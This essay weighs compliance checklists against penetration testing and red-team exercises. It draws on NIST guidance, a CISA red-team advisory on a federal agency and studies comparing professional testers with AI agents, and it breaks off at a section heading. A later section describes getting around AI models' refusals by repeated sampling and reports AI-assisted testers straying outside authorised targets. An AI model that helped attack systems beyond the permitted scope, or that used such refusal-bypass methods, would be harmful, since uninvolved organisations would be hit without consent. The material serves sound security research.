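# The case for keeping compliance baselines alongside adversarial security testing

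## What a checklist shows and what a staged attack shows

Organisations and their regulators check computer security mainly by seeing whether each organisation has the safeguards on a list, or by paying people to try to break in. Many regulated industries use some of both, so the dispute is mostly over the mix. It is a sharp one because the people paid to break in often succeed, even against organisations that have passed their audits. Some critics conclude that regulators should drop the lists and test by attack. Their opponents answer that a list does several jobs a staged attack cannot, and that the results of staged attacks are less reliable than they look.

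### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes security standards for the US government's computers. A *security control* is a single safeguard, such as multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) or patching within a set number of days. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a 492-page catalogue of these controls that is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for everyone else.

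A *compliance baseline* is a fixed list of controls that every organisation in a class must have. Federal practice is a little looser, because NIST presents its baselines as a starting point for choosing controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An unofficial tally, cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, puts them at 149, 287 and 370 items, counting optional enhancements to a control separately.

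An *assessment* is a check, by the organisation itself or an outsider, of whether the controls on the list are in place. The assessor reads documents and settings, interviews staff and sometimes tries out a control. NIST released the current edition of its assessment procedures, SP 800-53A, in 2022 (NIST, 2022). When it announced the draft, it wrote that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork" and should establish whether a control works as intended and achieves its purpose. Many other schemes require much less, and some require only a questionnaire that the organisation fills in about itself.

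A *penetration test* is a time-limited, authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined set of systems. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (NIST SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers and managers first agree on the rules and goals. The testers then scan the network for machines, work out what software each one runs, compare it with databases of known flaws, and try to exploit what they find. A successful exploit often gives them only a foothold, so they return to discovery, examine the network from inside the captured machine, and attack from there. In most tests, they look for combinations of modest weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would.

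A *red team* is a group of authorised attackers who imitate a real adversary, pursue a goal, such as copying a particular database, and usually try to avoid detection. The official US definition, on NIST's *red team* glossary page, adds that the exercise should also show what works for the defenders. Scarfone and colleagues describe a similar exercise, covert testing, which senior management knows about but the IT staff do not. Covert testing takes longer and costs more than an announced test because the attackers have to move slowly to stay hidden. It also gives a better picture of security on an ordinary day, when nobody is on the alert. *Adversarial testing* covers both penetration tests and red-team exercises.

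The two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests. Penetration testing is control CA-8 in NIST's catalogue, and red-team exercises are one of its optional enhancements. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, an unofficial copy of the entry, lists it in the high baseline only. An agency therefore has to arrange an attack on a high-impact system to meet its checklist, but not on a low-impact one. A set of rules that requires both a baseline and adversarial testing is a *hybrid regime*.

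### What each result proves

Regulators want assurance, by which NIST means grounds for justified confidence that a claim is true. Assurance always concerns a particular claim, and a staged attack and a compliance assessment provide evidence about different claims.

A successful attack shows that at least one path into the system exists, even if the system has passed its audit. What else it shows depends on the access the testers had at the start. Organisations often start testers with an ordinary employee's access. A success from that position shows what a dishonest employee could do, or an intruder who had already got past the outer defences, but it does not show that an outsider could get that far. A successful attack also does not show how many other paths exist.

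If an attack fails, all that follows is that this team, with this much time and this scope, found no path. A little arithmetic shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose an experienced observer thinks it 90% likely that a company has a usable path, and thinks a two-week team would find such a path seven times in ten. After a failed attack the probability that a path exists is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 0.73.

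The failed attack lowers the estimated chance that the network has a way in from 90% to 73%, whereas a successful one would have raised it to 100%. The 70% chance that the testers would find an existing way in is also a guess, and it depends heavily on the team, because professional testers given the same network differ a good deal in what they find. Scarfone and colleagues point out that real attackers can take as long as they need and use techniques that an organisation would forbid its own testers for fear of crashing something.

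A passed assessment shows that the listed controls were present where the assessor looked. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a guide to worked examples for an older edition of the catalogue, sets out three levels of coverage. The basic level uses a representative sample of the things to be checked, the middle level adds specific items that matter most, and the top level uses a "sufficiently large" sample. Depth also varies by level. At the basic level the assessor checks a document for its required content and obvious errors, and only at the top level does the assessor analyse it thoroughly. Two organisations can therefore pass the same assessment on quite different evidence. At any level, a pass doesn't show whether there are weaknesses that no item on the list covers.

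A failed compliance assessment shows that a required safeguard is missing, which may or may not give an attacker anything to use. When penetration testers exploit a flaw, they confirm that it matters.

NIST's publications differ on how much a red team covers. In its 2020 catalogue, NIST credits red-team exercises with "a comprehensive assessment" of an organisation's security. Scarfone and colleagues had earlier written that covert testing does not test every control, find every vulnerability or assess every system, and that it usually gets in through the most basic flaws. Both can be right if "comprehensive" refers to kinds of defence, since a red team tests technology, staff and incident response together, but on a small part of the network. Scarfone and colleagues think testing can give a more accurate picture of security than examining documents and settings, but is less likely to reveal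 weaknesses in policy and configuration, so they recommend combining the two.

### One company, two methods

A hypothetical company has 1,000 machines and five security weaknesses. Its regulator requires a baseline of 20 controls, including prompt patching, tested backups and a ban on factory-set passwords. An assessor reads the policies, interviews the IT staff and inspects 50 machines drawn at random from the company's inventory. Separately, a red team gets two weeks to reach the customer database unnoticed. It tricks an employee into opening an infected attachment on day three, finds an administrator's password on day five and is in the database by day nine, after touching a dozen machines.

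| Weakness | On the list? | Assessment | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 laptops lack a required patch | Yes | Probably catches it | Misses it, unless one of the 40 is on the route |
| Nobody has ever tried to restore the backups | Yes | Catches it | Misses it; the route does not involve backups |
| A forgotten test server still has its factory-set password | Yes | Misses it; the server is not in the inventory | Might catch it, though a team in hiding scans sparingly |
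| An administrator's password sits in a file that all staff can read | No | Misses it | Catches it and uses it |
| A flaw in the website opens a second route to the database | No | Misses it | Misses it; the team already has a way in |

The top row includes "probably" because the result depends on sampling. With 40 unpatched laptops among roughly 1,000 machines, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If only one laptop lacked the patch, the chance would drop to 5%. An automated scan for missing patches would do far better on this item because it can check every machine, but it would not find the password file.

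If the company had hired only the assessor, it would have patched the laptops, tested the backups and passed all 20 items, but the customer database would have been as exposed as before. If it had hired only the red team, it would have removed the password file but carried on with backups that might not work after a ransomware attack. The website flaw would have remained even if the company had hired both.

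This example is invented, and changing its details could change the results. If the checklist had a twenty-first item about stored passwords, the assessor would have a good chance of finding the file. With two months to work, the red team might well find the website flaw. But someone would have to think of the extra item and pay for the two months of testing.

### The objection, and the case for keeping the list

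The critics' argument starts from the company that passed on all 20 items. Red teams do breach organisations with good ratings, and one got deep into a US federal agency. The critics say this is to be expected, since attackers can target things that aren't on the list. In their view, a good rating is worse than none, because executives mistake conformity to a document for safety, whereas an organisation that knew it couldn't judge its own security would investigate. Compliance also uses up the security budget, because skilled staff spend hours collecting evidence for an assessor instead of looking for the password file. Once managers reward a pass, staff will satisfy the wording of each item with as little work as possible. The list also goes out of date as attackers change their methods. The critics conclude that a regulator who wants to keep attackers out should measure whether they can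 get in.

People who defend baselines can accept that all of this happens and still make four claims about what would be lost without them. The most basic is that a baseline covers every organisation in a class and, within each one, machines and procedures that no attacker happened to reach. Because every organisation answers the same questions, a regulator, insurer or customer can compare one with another, or with itself a year earlier. A written requirement is also enforceable, because a court can decide whether a company had multi-factor login on a given date much more easily than whether it was "secure". Finally, checking a list costs less than mounting an attack, which settles the choice for small organisations that could never afford a red team.

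They add three complaints about adversarial testing. Different testers looking at the same network at the same time report different findings. A test also covers only the systems in the contract and, within those, the route that worked. Finally, the results are hard to reproduce. Outsiders who doubt a checklist assessment can recheck the same 20 items, but nobody can rerun last spring's intrusion on a network that has changed since, against staff who now know what to look for.

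All seven claims could be true and the objection could still be right. Coverage, comparability, enforceability and low cost are worth having only if the controls on the list make organisations harder to break into or limit the damage when someone does break in. Otherwise, the regulator is enforcing the wrong measurement, even if it does so at low cost. The case for baselines therefore depends heavily on whether organisations that meet them suffer fewer or milder breaches, which is a question of fact. Similarly, testing can be useful even if the complaints about it are true. Findings may vary with the tester, but a company that learns of one real path to its database is still better off.

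The dispute matters a great deal for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They most need to protect their *model weights*, the files of learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels stolen card numbers, and it can't patch the thief's copy. Attackers need only one overlooked path, and they may include governments with far more patience than any two-week team, so the critics' worry about false confidence is especially serious here. But lawmakers also have to decide what these companies must have in place before anyone attacks them, and they need some way to tell from outside whether a company has done it. A report that a red team tried for two weeks and failed helps them very little with either.

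## A red team inside a US federal agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the computers of the US government's civilian agencies, and the law lets it hunt for weaknesses in them with or without an agency's permission. In 2023 it used that power on a large agency it has not named. CISA's account, published in July 2024 as advisory AA24-193A, is detailed enough to test the coverage argument. The agency already had to meet a long list of controls, so a reader can check whether the list covered each thing that went wrong.

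### Eight months on the network

CISA calls this kind of exercise a SILENTSHIELD assessment. This one lasted about eight months. For the first five, the red team imitated hackers working for a foreign government, without warning the agency's defenders. Its goal was to take over the agency's domain, the central system that controls who can log in to which Windows machines, and then to look for routes into other organisations. Once it had done that, it switched to a wider and often cruder set of tools to see what the defenders would notice. It left the system logs alone so that the defenders could later reconstruct what it had done. In the last three months, the team worked openly with the agency's staff.

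The red team got in by two routes. The first was a web server with a publicly known flaw that the agency had failed to patch for three months. Behind it, the team found old backup files that any user could read, which contained the scrambled password of an account with administrator rights. The password was weak, and the team cracked it quickly. That account gave the team access to much of the surrounding network, which ran on Solaris, a server operating system. The team got into the rest by capturing the password of an account that the agency used to scan its machines for vulnerabilities. Even then, it could not cross into the Windows network, because it had no passwords that worked there.

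The red team sent phishing emails to staff who regularly dealt with the public, and one employee was deceived. From that person's computer, the team searched the agency's shared folders and found a former employee's file containing the user names and passwords of several privileged accounts. Two of the passwords had not changed in more than eight years. With these credentials and a few more steps, the team gained control of the whole domain and reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. The team then followed the agency's trusted connections to other federal organisations and reached a machine belonging to a partner's partner. CISA says regular assessments and audits rarely test such routes because the routes cross boundaries of ownership and legal agreement.

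CISA's summary describes the red team as undetected throughout the first phase, which is fair for the intrusion as a whole, but people and software in the agency noticed parts of it. Security software quarantined some of the team's tools, including the one in the first deceptive email, but reading those alerts was not always part of anyone's daily routine. Solaris administrators spent weeks looking into strange traffic while the red team watched them and moved its tools elsewhere. The administrators never told the security operations centre, which was responsible for spotting intrusions. The agency's forensic staff wrote a report on the first break-in, but it covered only the vulnerable servers and missed how far the team had gone from there. Five months in, the red team told the operations centre what was happening.

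Soon after getting in, the red team told its few trusted contacts at the agency about the unpatched server. The agency took more than two weeks to apply a patch that was already available. In roughly that time, ready-made code for exploiting the flaw became public, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited it.

During the collaborative phase, the red team withheld file names and addresses so that the defenders would learn to find the intrusion themselves. Their first attempts were narrow. A detection rule written around one captured tool found several similar copies but none of the six other families of tools in use. With weekly meetings, the defenders got faster and began to find techniques they had not known about. CISA concluded that the agency had too few controls to prevent and detect an attack, handled its logs badly, divided its technical staff into teams that did not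 talk to each other, and looked for known tools instead of suspicious behaviour. CISA also recommended several layers of defence, so that one lapse would not expose everything.

### What the law already required

The agency's obligations came from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the law requires every agency to develop, document and carry out a security programme. The law also makes NIST's standards mandatory and has agencies report each year to Congress and the White House's budget office, according to an audit of CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general.

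An inspector general is an agency's internal but independent watchdog. Every year the inspector general, or an outside auditor, rates the agency's security programme on a five-level scale. Level 4, "managed and measurable", normally counts as effective, although inspectors general may call a programme effective at a lower level. The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) shows that inspectors general rated 51 agencies' programmes effective that year, against 45 in 2019 and a peak of 55 in 2021. Among the two dozen largest agencies, the number rose from five in 2019 to eight in 2023. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) shows that about 60% of all agencies had an effective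 programme throughout those four years.

The large agencies look much better on the data they submit themselves. By those figures, 23 of them averaged 87 points out of 100 in fiscal 2023, and twelve scored above 90, up from one the year before. The points and the ratings measure somewhat different things, so the gap doesn't prove that any agency overstated its own security, but it does suggest that a regulator's view of federal security would depend on who reported the data.

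FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* describes complaints from both agencies and inspectors general that some of the measures are not useful. They told GAO that good measures would be tied to clear goals and would account for risk, staffing and agency size. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) gave the agency a good rating, Level 4, for fiscal 2025 but still identified deficiencies in three areas.

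CISA did not disclose the rating of the agency it attacked, which limits what can be concluded from the case. Only about a third of large agencies had an effective rating that year, so on the base rate alone this one was more likely to have failed its audits than passed them, although people sometimes cite it as an organisation that passed and was breached anyway.

### The findings against the list

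The table compares CISA's 16 numbered findings with NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. It sorts them by whether a required control was missing, existed on paper but did not work, or was never in the baseline. The sorting is a judgement, because CISA did not publish the agency's security plans or say what the agency's auditors had checked.

| CISA's finding | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
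| 1. Most machines could send data out to large parts of the internet | Missing | The baseline calls for blocking traffic unless there is a reason to allow it |
| 2. The network had few internal barriers | Missing | The baseline calls for control of traffic inside the network too |
| 3. Links to partner organisations let the team through | Missing | Agencies must manage such links, and these allowed far too much |
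| 4. Investigators discussed the case on the captured network | On paper | They had a separate domain for this work but did not keep to it |
| 5. The team got round the system that manages accounts | On paper | The system blocked some attacks, but not every account was enrolled |
| 6. Administrators of different ranks shared machines | On paper | The agency had defined the roles but did not keep them apart |
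| 7. Analysts lacked the logs they needed | On paper | The agency had logs, but kept them too briefly or left them unread |
| 8. Staff did not always review security alerts | On paper | The software had caught several of the team's tools |
| 9. Investigators trusted file dates that the team had faked | Not on the list | This was a lapse of skill |
| 10. Technical staff worked in separate teams with different tools | Not on the list | The baseline does not settle how to organise a department |
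| 11. The operations centre could not update detection rules quickly | Not on the list | Other teams controlled the tools |
| 12. The report on the first break-in was too narrow | On paper | The agency had a process for incidents and used it poorly |
| 13. Defenders looked for known tools and missed new ones | Not on the list | Monitoring of this kind could pass an assessment |
| 14. The team could read the detection rules from captured machines | Missing | The baseline calls for protection of log settings |
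| 15. Anyone could use the tools for remote administration | Missing | The baseline calls for limits on unneeded functions |
| 16. Nobody seemed to approve or track new software | Missing | The baseline calls for an inventory and a list of permitted programs |

Twelve of the 16 findings fall in the first two groups, six in each. Some placements are debatable, and a stricter reader might move findings 3, 4 and 14 to the last group, but the list would still have covered nine.

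The openings that did the most damage, the unpatched server and the bad passwords, are not among the 16. CISA treats bad passwords separately, as a problem that ordinary penetration tests also find. The coverage argument is most convincing here, because patching and passwords are among the most basic items on any baseline and are easy to check on every machine. A scan for missing patches would have flagged the server, and a simple query for password age would have found both eight-year-old passwords, along with any others that the red team never needed.

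The argument is less convincing about detection. All four findings in the last group concern how people noticed the attack and what they did next. An assessor can confirm that an agency employs analysts and has an incident plan, but will struggle to tell from documents whether the analysts would recognize a faked date or whether an administrator would report a suspicion. A live exercise tests those people, and this one also gave them three months of practice afterwards.

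Using so large a list as a yardstick is also a problem because some of its items are as broad as "monitor the system", and almost any failure will match one of them in hindsight. In Finding 13, for example, a defender of checklists could say that the agency breached the monitoring item because its monitoring did not work. On that reading, no attack could ever count against the list. Only specific matches deserve weight, such as patching or the software inventory, where an assessor could have given a definite answer beforehand.

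### A list that nobody enforces

A critic could accept the whole table and say it proves the opposite. The agency undergoes an evaluation every year and still failed twelve items on a mandatory list, which is what critics mean by a paper exercise. Having those items on the list did little good if nobody acted on them until attackers used them.

The strength of this reply depends on the inspector general's rating, which CISA left out. If the inspector general rated the programme effective, the assessment was wrong and the critics are right about it. If the rating was poor, the assessment was right and the agency then failed to act on problems it already knew about, which more red teams would not obviously fix.

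CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), advisory AA24-326A, describes a second exercise, this time requested by the target, an organisation in critical infrastructure, the sector that includes power and water supply. The team again took over a domain controller, a machine that runs a domain, and also reached a screen from which staff control industrial equipment (CISA, 2024). The federal agency was therefore not an isolated case. But two attacks can end in the same place for different reasons, and the outcome alone doesn't show whether the controls were missing, unused or irrelevant.

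Recent audits are more informative about that, since they look directly at whether agencies do what the list requires. They find a great many controls that exist only on paper:

- At the tax service, the IRS, six of seven sampled systems had critical flaws that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*.
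- GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) examined 22 large civilian agencies that had to list all their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. Two years after the deadline, 15 had a list and only seven had met all the requirements for it.
- The Small Business Administration had written its security policies but did not apply them consistently, its inspector general found in SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*.

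These failures are of the same sort as the unpatched server, and auditors found them without breaking into anything. That supports the defenders of checklists on one point, because the checks worked. But if inspectors general report much the same share of ineffective programmes four years running, verification alone isn't enough, and an agency that fails has to face some consequence.

CISA can order civilian agencies to take particular security measures by issuing "binding operational directives". Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than three quarters of those agencies missed a deadline in one such order on cloud security. The inspector general who looked into it said that CISA has no power to make agencies comply. GAO heard other explanations for the missing device lists, including technical obstacles, a shortage of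 resources and competing priorities. It also blamed the budget office for not issuing guidance for 2026, which left agencies without a clear timetable.

Staged attacks run into the same difficulty. The agency in the SILENTSHIELD exercise knew from the red team that the web server was open, and still needed more than two weeks to close it. Critics can fairly answer that the full exercise achieved what years of mandatory controls had not. The agency removed over 30% of its service accounts (accounts that belong to programs, not people), changed over 85% of their passwords and rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch. Seeing an intruder in its own network probably motivates an agency more than a rating does. But CISA had spent eight months on one agency, including three of regular meetings with its staff, and it is hard to see how it could do the same for every agency that needs it.

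### How an attack becomes an item on the list

Some compliance lists came directly from attackers' knowledge, though critics who complain that lists go out of date assume that the people who write them don't learn from attacks. The Critical Security Controls are a short set of priority safeguards now maintained by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. They go back to 2008, when the US Defense Department asked the National Security Agency to help it choose among the hundreds of controls then available. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so its staff knew which safeguards hindered attackers.

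CISA developed the Cybersecurity Performance Goals with NIST as a short list of minimum practices for all organisations. They are voluntary, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* traces them to a presidential memorandum of 2021. In the SILENTSHIELD advisory, CISA grouped its advice on the red team's findings under 14 headings. Under nine of them it cited an existing goal, such as dividing up the network or keeping an inventory, so those findings gave it no reason to lengthen the list. The other five, which include the scattered technical teams and the readable detection rules, are more useful to anyone revising it.

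In December 2025, CISA published a revision, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*. It adds a part on governance, meaning who in an organisation is responsible for security, which would roughly cover the problem of the agency's divided teams. ExecutiveGov quotes CISA's acting director on a year of consultation with hundreds of organisations and people, and says the new version draws on three years of operational experience. This revision cycle is slow compared with how quickly attackers adapt.

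CISA has a much faster process for individual software flaws. It keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and civilian agencies must fix each one by a set date. The flaw in the agency's web server was added on 2 February 2023, within weeks of the red team's break-in. This gave every other civilian agency a deadline for fixing it, but it seems to have come too late for this one, since the red team was probably already inside. If the agency had followed a general rule like the IRS's, which requires critical flaws to be fixed within 30 days, it would have fixed the server about two months earlier.

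## Ten professional testers on one network

CISA sent only one red team into the federal agency, so nobody can say what a second team would have found. Few organisations learn this, because they would have to pay several teams to attack the same network at about the same time. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professional testers and several AI agents attack the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines across 12 subnets (sections of a network with their own address ranges).

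Each tester received $2,000, an ordinary student account and an identical computer to attack from. They had access for four days and could spend up to ten active hours testing. Most held professional certificates in hacking, and four had found serious flaws in software with half a million users or more. As a baseline of sorts, the university scanned its machines for vulnerabilities every month, set deadlines for fixing them, and required firewalls and strict patching.

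Lin and colleagues scored each tester by adding up points for every valid flaw:

score = Σ (complexity + severity)

Severity runs from 1 point for a piece of information to 8 for a critical flaw. Complexity is the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it, each rated on a ten-point scale. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it earned no exploitation points and also lost a fifth of their value from the rest of the score. A critical flaw rated 3 for both detection and exploitation earned 14 points for a tester who exploited it and 10.4 for one who only confirmed it.

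The testers reported between 3 and 13 valid findings each, and their scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. Two of them reported 13 flaws each and, judging by the titles of their findings, had none in common. One scored 111.4 and the other 85.8, mainly because the first exploited more of the flaws. The first earned fewer points for severity, 44 compared with 64. Lin and colleagues rewarded complexity because they wanted to measure skill, but a client would usually care more about flaws that are easy to exploit.

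The testers also disagreed about how serious a flaw was. Three of them reported the same factory-set password on a group of remote-control devices. One rated it critical, one high and one informational.

### How much ten people missed

The ten testers reported 69 valid findings, which covered 49 distinct flaws. The average tester found about 14% of those 49, and the best found about 27%. A client who hired five of the ten at random would have learned of about 28 flaws on average. The tenth tester still added about four that the other nine had missed.

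The 49 are only the flaws that somebody found. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest several times and want to know how many species they have never seen. One of their tools, the Chao2 estimator, works from the rare sightings. If many species turn up in a single survey and few turn up in two, there are probably a lot more that turned up in none. For *m* testers who together found *S* flaws, of which Q₁ came from exactly one tester and Q₂ from exactly two, the estimated total is

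N = S + ((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

The formula comes from a simple model in which every tester has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The expected number of flaws that nobody finds is N(1 − p)^m. The expected number with one finder is Nmp(1 − p)^(m−1), and with two finders, N × m(m − 1)/2 × p²(1 − p)^(m−2). Squaring the one-finder number and dividing by twice the two-finder number gives N(1 − p)^m × m/(m − 1), and multiplying that by (m − 1)/m gives the expected number that nobody finds. In reality, some flaws are much easier to find than others, which makes the formula's estimate too low, so ecologists usually treat it as a lower bound.

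Lin and colleagues write that eight testers found one particular flaw, six found another, and one or two found most of the rest. If that holds for all of the rest, the totals of 49 flaws and 69 findings mean that 39 flaws were found once and 8 were found twice. Their appendix lists every finding, and matching the titles by hand gives slightly different counts.

| Number of testers who found the flaw | Flaws, from the study's text | Flaws, from matching titles |
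|---|---|---|
| One | 39 | 40 |
| Two | 8 | 5 |
| Three | 0 | 2 |
| Six | 1 | 1 |
| Seven | 0 | 1 |
| Eight | 1 | 0 |
| **Chao2 estimate of all flaws** | **135** | **193** |

The estimate shifts by nearly 60 when the number of flaws found twice changes by three, so neither figure is reliable. A small-sample variant of the formula gives 123 and 166. But even the lowest of these estimates implies that the ten professionals together found only about 40% of the flaws, and that a typical tester found about one in twenty.

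There are other reasons for caution. The model treats the testers as interchangeable, but when flaws are counted by title, the two busiest testers account for half of those that only one person found. It also treats the testers as independent, but they began with much the same scanning tools, which would make their lists overlap more and lead the model to underestimate how many flaws they all missed. The count depends on what is classed as a flaw, since the appendix lists three generations of outdated Dell controllers separately but groups several weaknesses in remote logins together. Many of the flaws are also minor, such as outdated encryption settings, so not all 135 would give an attacker a way in.

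### The same verdict from different lists

All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them administrator-level control of a system. The university could have hired any one of them and learned that an attacker with a student's account could do real damage. The results were fully repeatable on that question, which a critic of checklists can fairly call the most important one.

The lists of flaws varied from tester to tester, and organisations need the list to fix anything. After fixing every flaw in an average report, the university would still have had about 42 of the 49 known flaws. If it had hired a different tester a year later, most of the flaws in the second report would probably not have been in the first, even if the network had not changed. A regulator comparing the two reports might think security had improved or worsened when only the tester had changed.

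Two flaws also contributed a lot to the unanimous verdict. The first was a set of devices called TinyPilots, which let anyone control certain Windows computers from a web page without logging in. The second was a factory-set password on the controllers that administrators use to manage Dell servers remotely. Nearly every tester found at least one of them. Going by the titles, eight of the ten lists would still have contained a critical flaw if the university had fixed both beforehand, but the highest scorer's would not.

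An assessor could have found the factory-set passwords on every controller the university knew about, much as a simple query would have found the federal agency's old passwords. But the university's passwords were there even though it already had minimum standards and monthly scans. Lin and colleagues do not say whether the standards covered those devices, so we can't tell whether the standards were incomplete or not followed.

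On a harder target, testers can differ even on whether an attacker can get in. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people identical copies of a network with an outer zone facing the internet and internal machines behind it. Twenty of them worked for eight hours without AI. All twenty broke into the outer zone, but only three reached an internal machine. Those three showed that an outsider could get that far, but a client who hired one of the twenty at random would have had a 17 in 20 chance of getting a tester who didn't. At that rate, the client would need 15 testers for a 90% chance that at least one got through. The testers' lists of findings also varied. The unaided testers had a median of 2 findings and a mean of 5.6, while the group as a whole found 62 distinct flaws.

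### What a longer test might change

Both experiments were short. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve security professionals, who said a penetration test usually takes 5 to 10 days of work and a red-team exercise 30 or more. With more time, the testers at the university would have covered more of the 8,000 machines, and their lists would presumably have overlapped more. So the university study probably exaggerates how much full-length tests differ from one another. It is even weaker evidence about long red-team exercises, which are not meant to produce a list of flaws.

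Lin and colleagues also arranged for the university's IT staff, who knew about the test, to approve suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which made it easier to break in. Normal defences would probably have stopped some testers but not others, widening the gap between them. Ten people are also too few for statistical tests of who was better than whom.

A more important gap for the dispute over baselines is that nobody sent ten assessors round the same university with the same checklist. They would probably have agreed with each other more than the testers did, because they would all have been looking for the same things, but their samples would also have differed, and the study contains no evidence that they would have agreed more.

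Some of the variation among testers comes from method, not talent. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied four techniques to OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. In two, people attacked the running program, following either a written plan based on a published security standard or their own hunches. In the other two, software attacked the running program or analyzed its source code. The source code tools found the most flaws, but the people following hunches found more of the severe ones. Each technique found flaws that the other three missed.

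The experiment followed up on *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Williams and colleagues, 2013), which tried the same four techniques on three smaller health-record systems and also found that the flaws each technique found barely overlapped. The two studies disagree on efficiency. Automated attack tools found the most flaws per hour in the earlier study, whereas people did as well as the tools or better in the later one. The earlier study also found that testers with a written plan were more effective than testers without one. This slightly supports using lists, though here an attacker was using the list.

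### Whether success rates can be compared

Even if lists of flaws vary, a regulator might still hope to compare organisations by a number, such as how often attackers succeed. People who test AI models have tried this for years. Their red-teaming usually means trying to make a model produce something its developer forbids, and they report an attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests the model answered.

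Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates can be compared only if both measure the same thing and measure it accurately. They conclude that published comparisons often fail to meet these conditions.

Their main example of the first problem is a paper that reported an 89% success rate for a new way of getting around a model's refusals, compared with 31% for an established method. The new method had 392 tries at each request, from which the researchers kept the most promising response, while the old method had one try. A trick that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison provides very little evidence about which method is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests 50 times, with no trick, they got one supposedly safe model to answer 83% of them.

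The second problem is that a person, or more often another AI model, must judge whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. If the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the measured attack success rates can be 46% and 60%. Researchers had also counted some harmless requests as harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

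Penetration tests have the same weaknesses. Someone with two weeks gets many more tries than someone with ten hours, and one firm may count finding a flaw as a success while another requires exploiting it. Regulators can narrow such differences by specifying the attacker in advance, as some do for banks and nuclear plants. Chouldechova and colleagues add that these differences don't matter when red-teaming serves only to show that a failure is possible. The ten testers' shared verdict is also most useful as evidence that a failure is possible.

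Even an accurate rate can be uninformative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that an attack's value as evidence depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe targets. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A failure leaves those odds unchanged if the attack succeeds against 90% of both.

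Suppose a red team breaks into 95% of badly protected organisations and 90% of well-protected ones. When it breaks into a particular organisation, the odds that the organisation is badly protected rise by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The organisation learns something useful about its own network, but a regulator who wants to know which of a hundred companies is neglecting security learns almost nothing. A very high success rate impresses boards, but it also makes a red team's results a poor basis for ranking companies.

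### Testers at $18 an hour

The argument so far is based on the assumption that attacks require scarce, expensive people. If software can carry them out, a company could run twenty attacks instead of one and pool the results, which would reduce the variation and the cost. This is probably the most serious challenge to the case for baselines, and the university study provides some early evidence for it.

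Lin and colleagues built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which one AI model directs a group of others, and ran it in two versions. The better version made 9 valid findings in its first ten hours, scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten professionals. The other made 6 valid findings, scored 53.2 and beat half of the professionals. The weaker version cost $18 an hour, the figure often quoted, while the better one cost $59, about the same as the $60 an average American penetration tester earns. The remaining agents did worse, and three of them produced nothing, two because the underlying models refused the task.

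The hourly figures cover only the fees for using the models. A researcher also watched every agent throughout and could stop it, a member of the university's IT staff watched the network, and someone had to check the results. Five of the cheaper version's 11 findings were false or duplicates. Ten 16-hour runs of it would cost about $2,900, not much more than Lin and colleagues paid a single professional, but if each run produced as many bad findings, the client could have around 50 false or duplicate reports to filter out.

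Newer models still need supervision. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 participants who could use an AI coding assistant strayed outside the systems they had permission to attack, compared with two of the 20 who worked without AI. The aided group made 505 such attempts and the unaided group made eight, although four people made most of the 505. This does no harm on a copy of a network, but on a live one it could mean attacking a supplier or customer who never agreed to a test.

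The aided participants did much better, though, averaging 15.3 findings instead of 5.6. Thirteen of the 20 reached an internal machine, instead of three. At that rate, a client would need three testers rather than 15 for a better than 90% chance that at least one got through.

#### What repetition does to the variation

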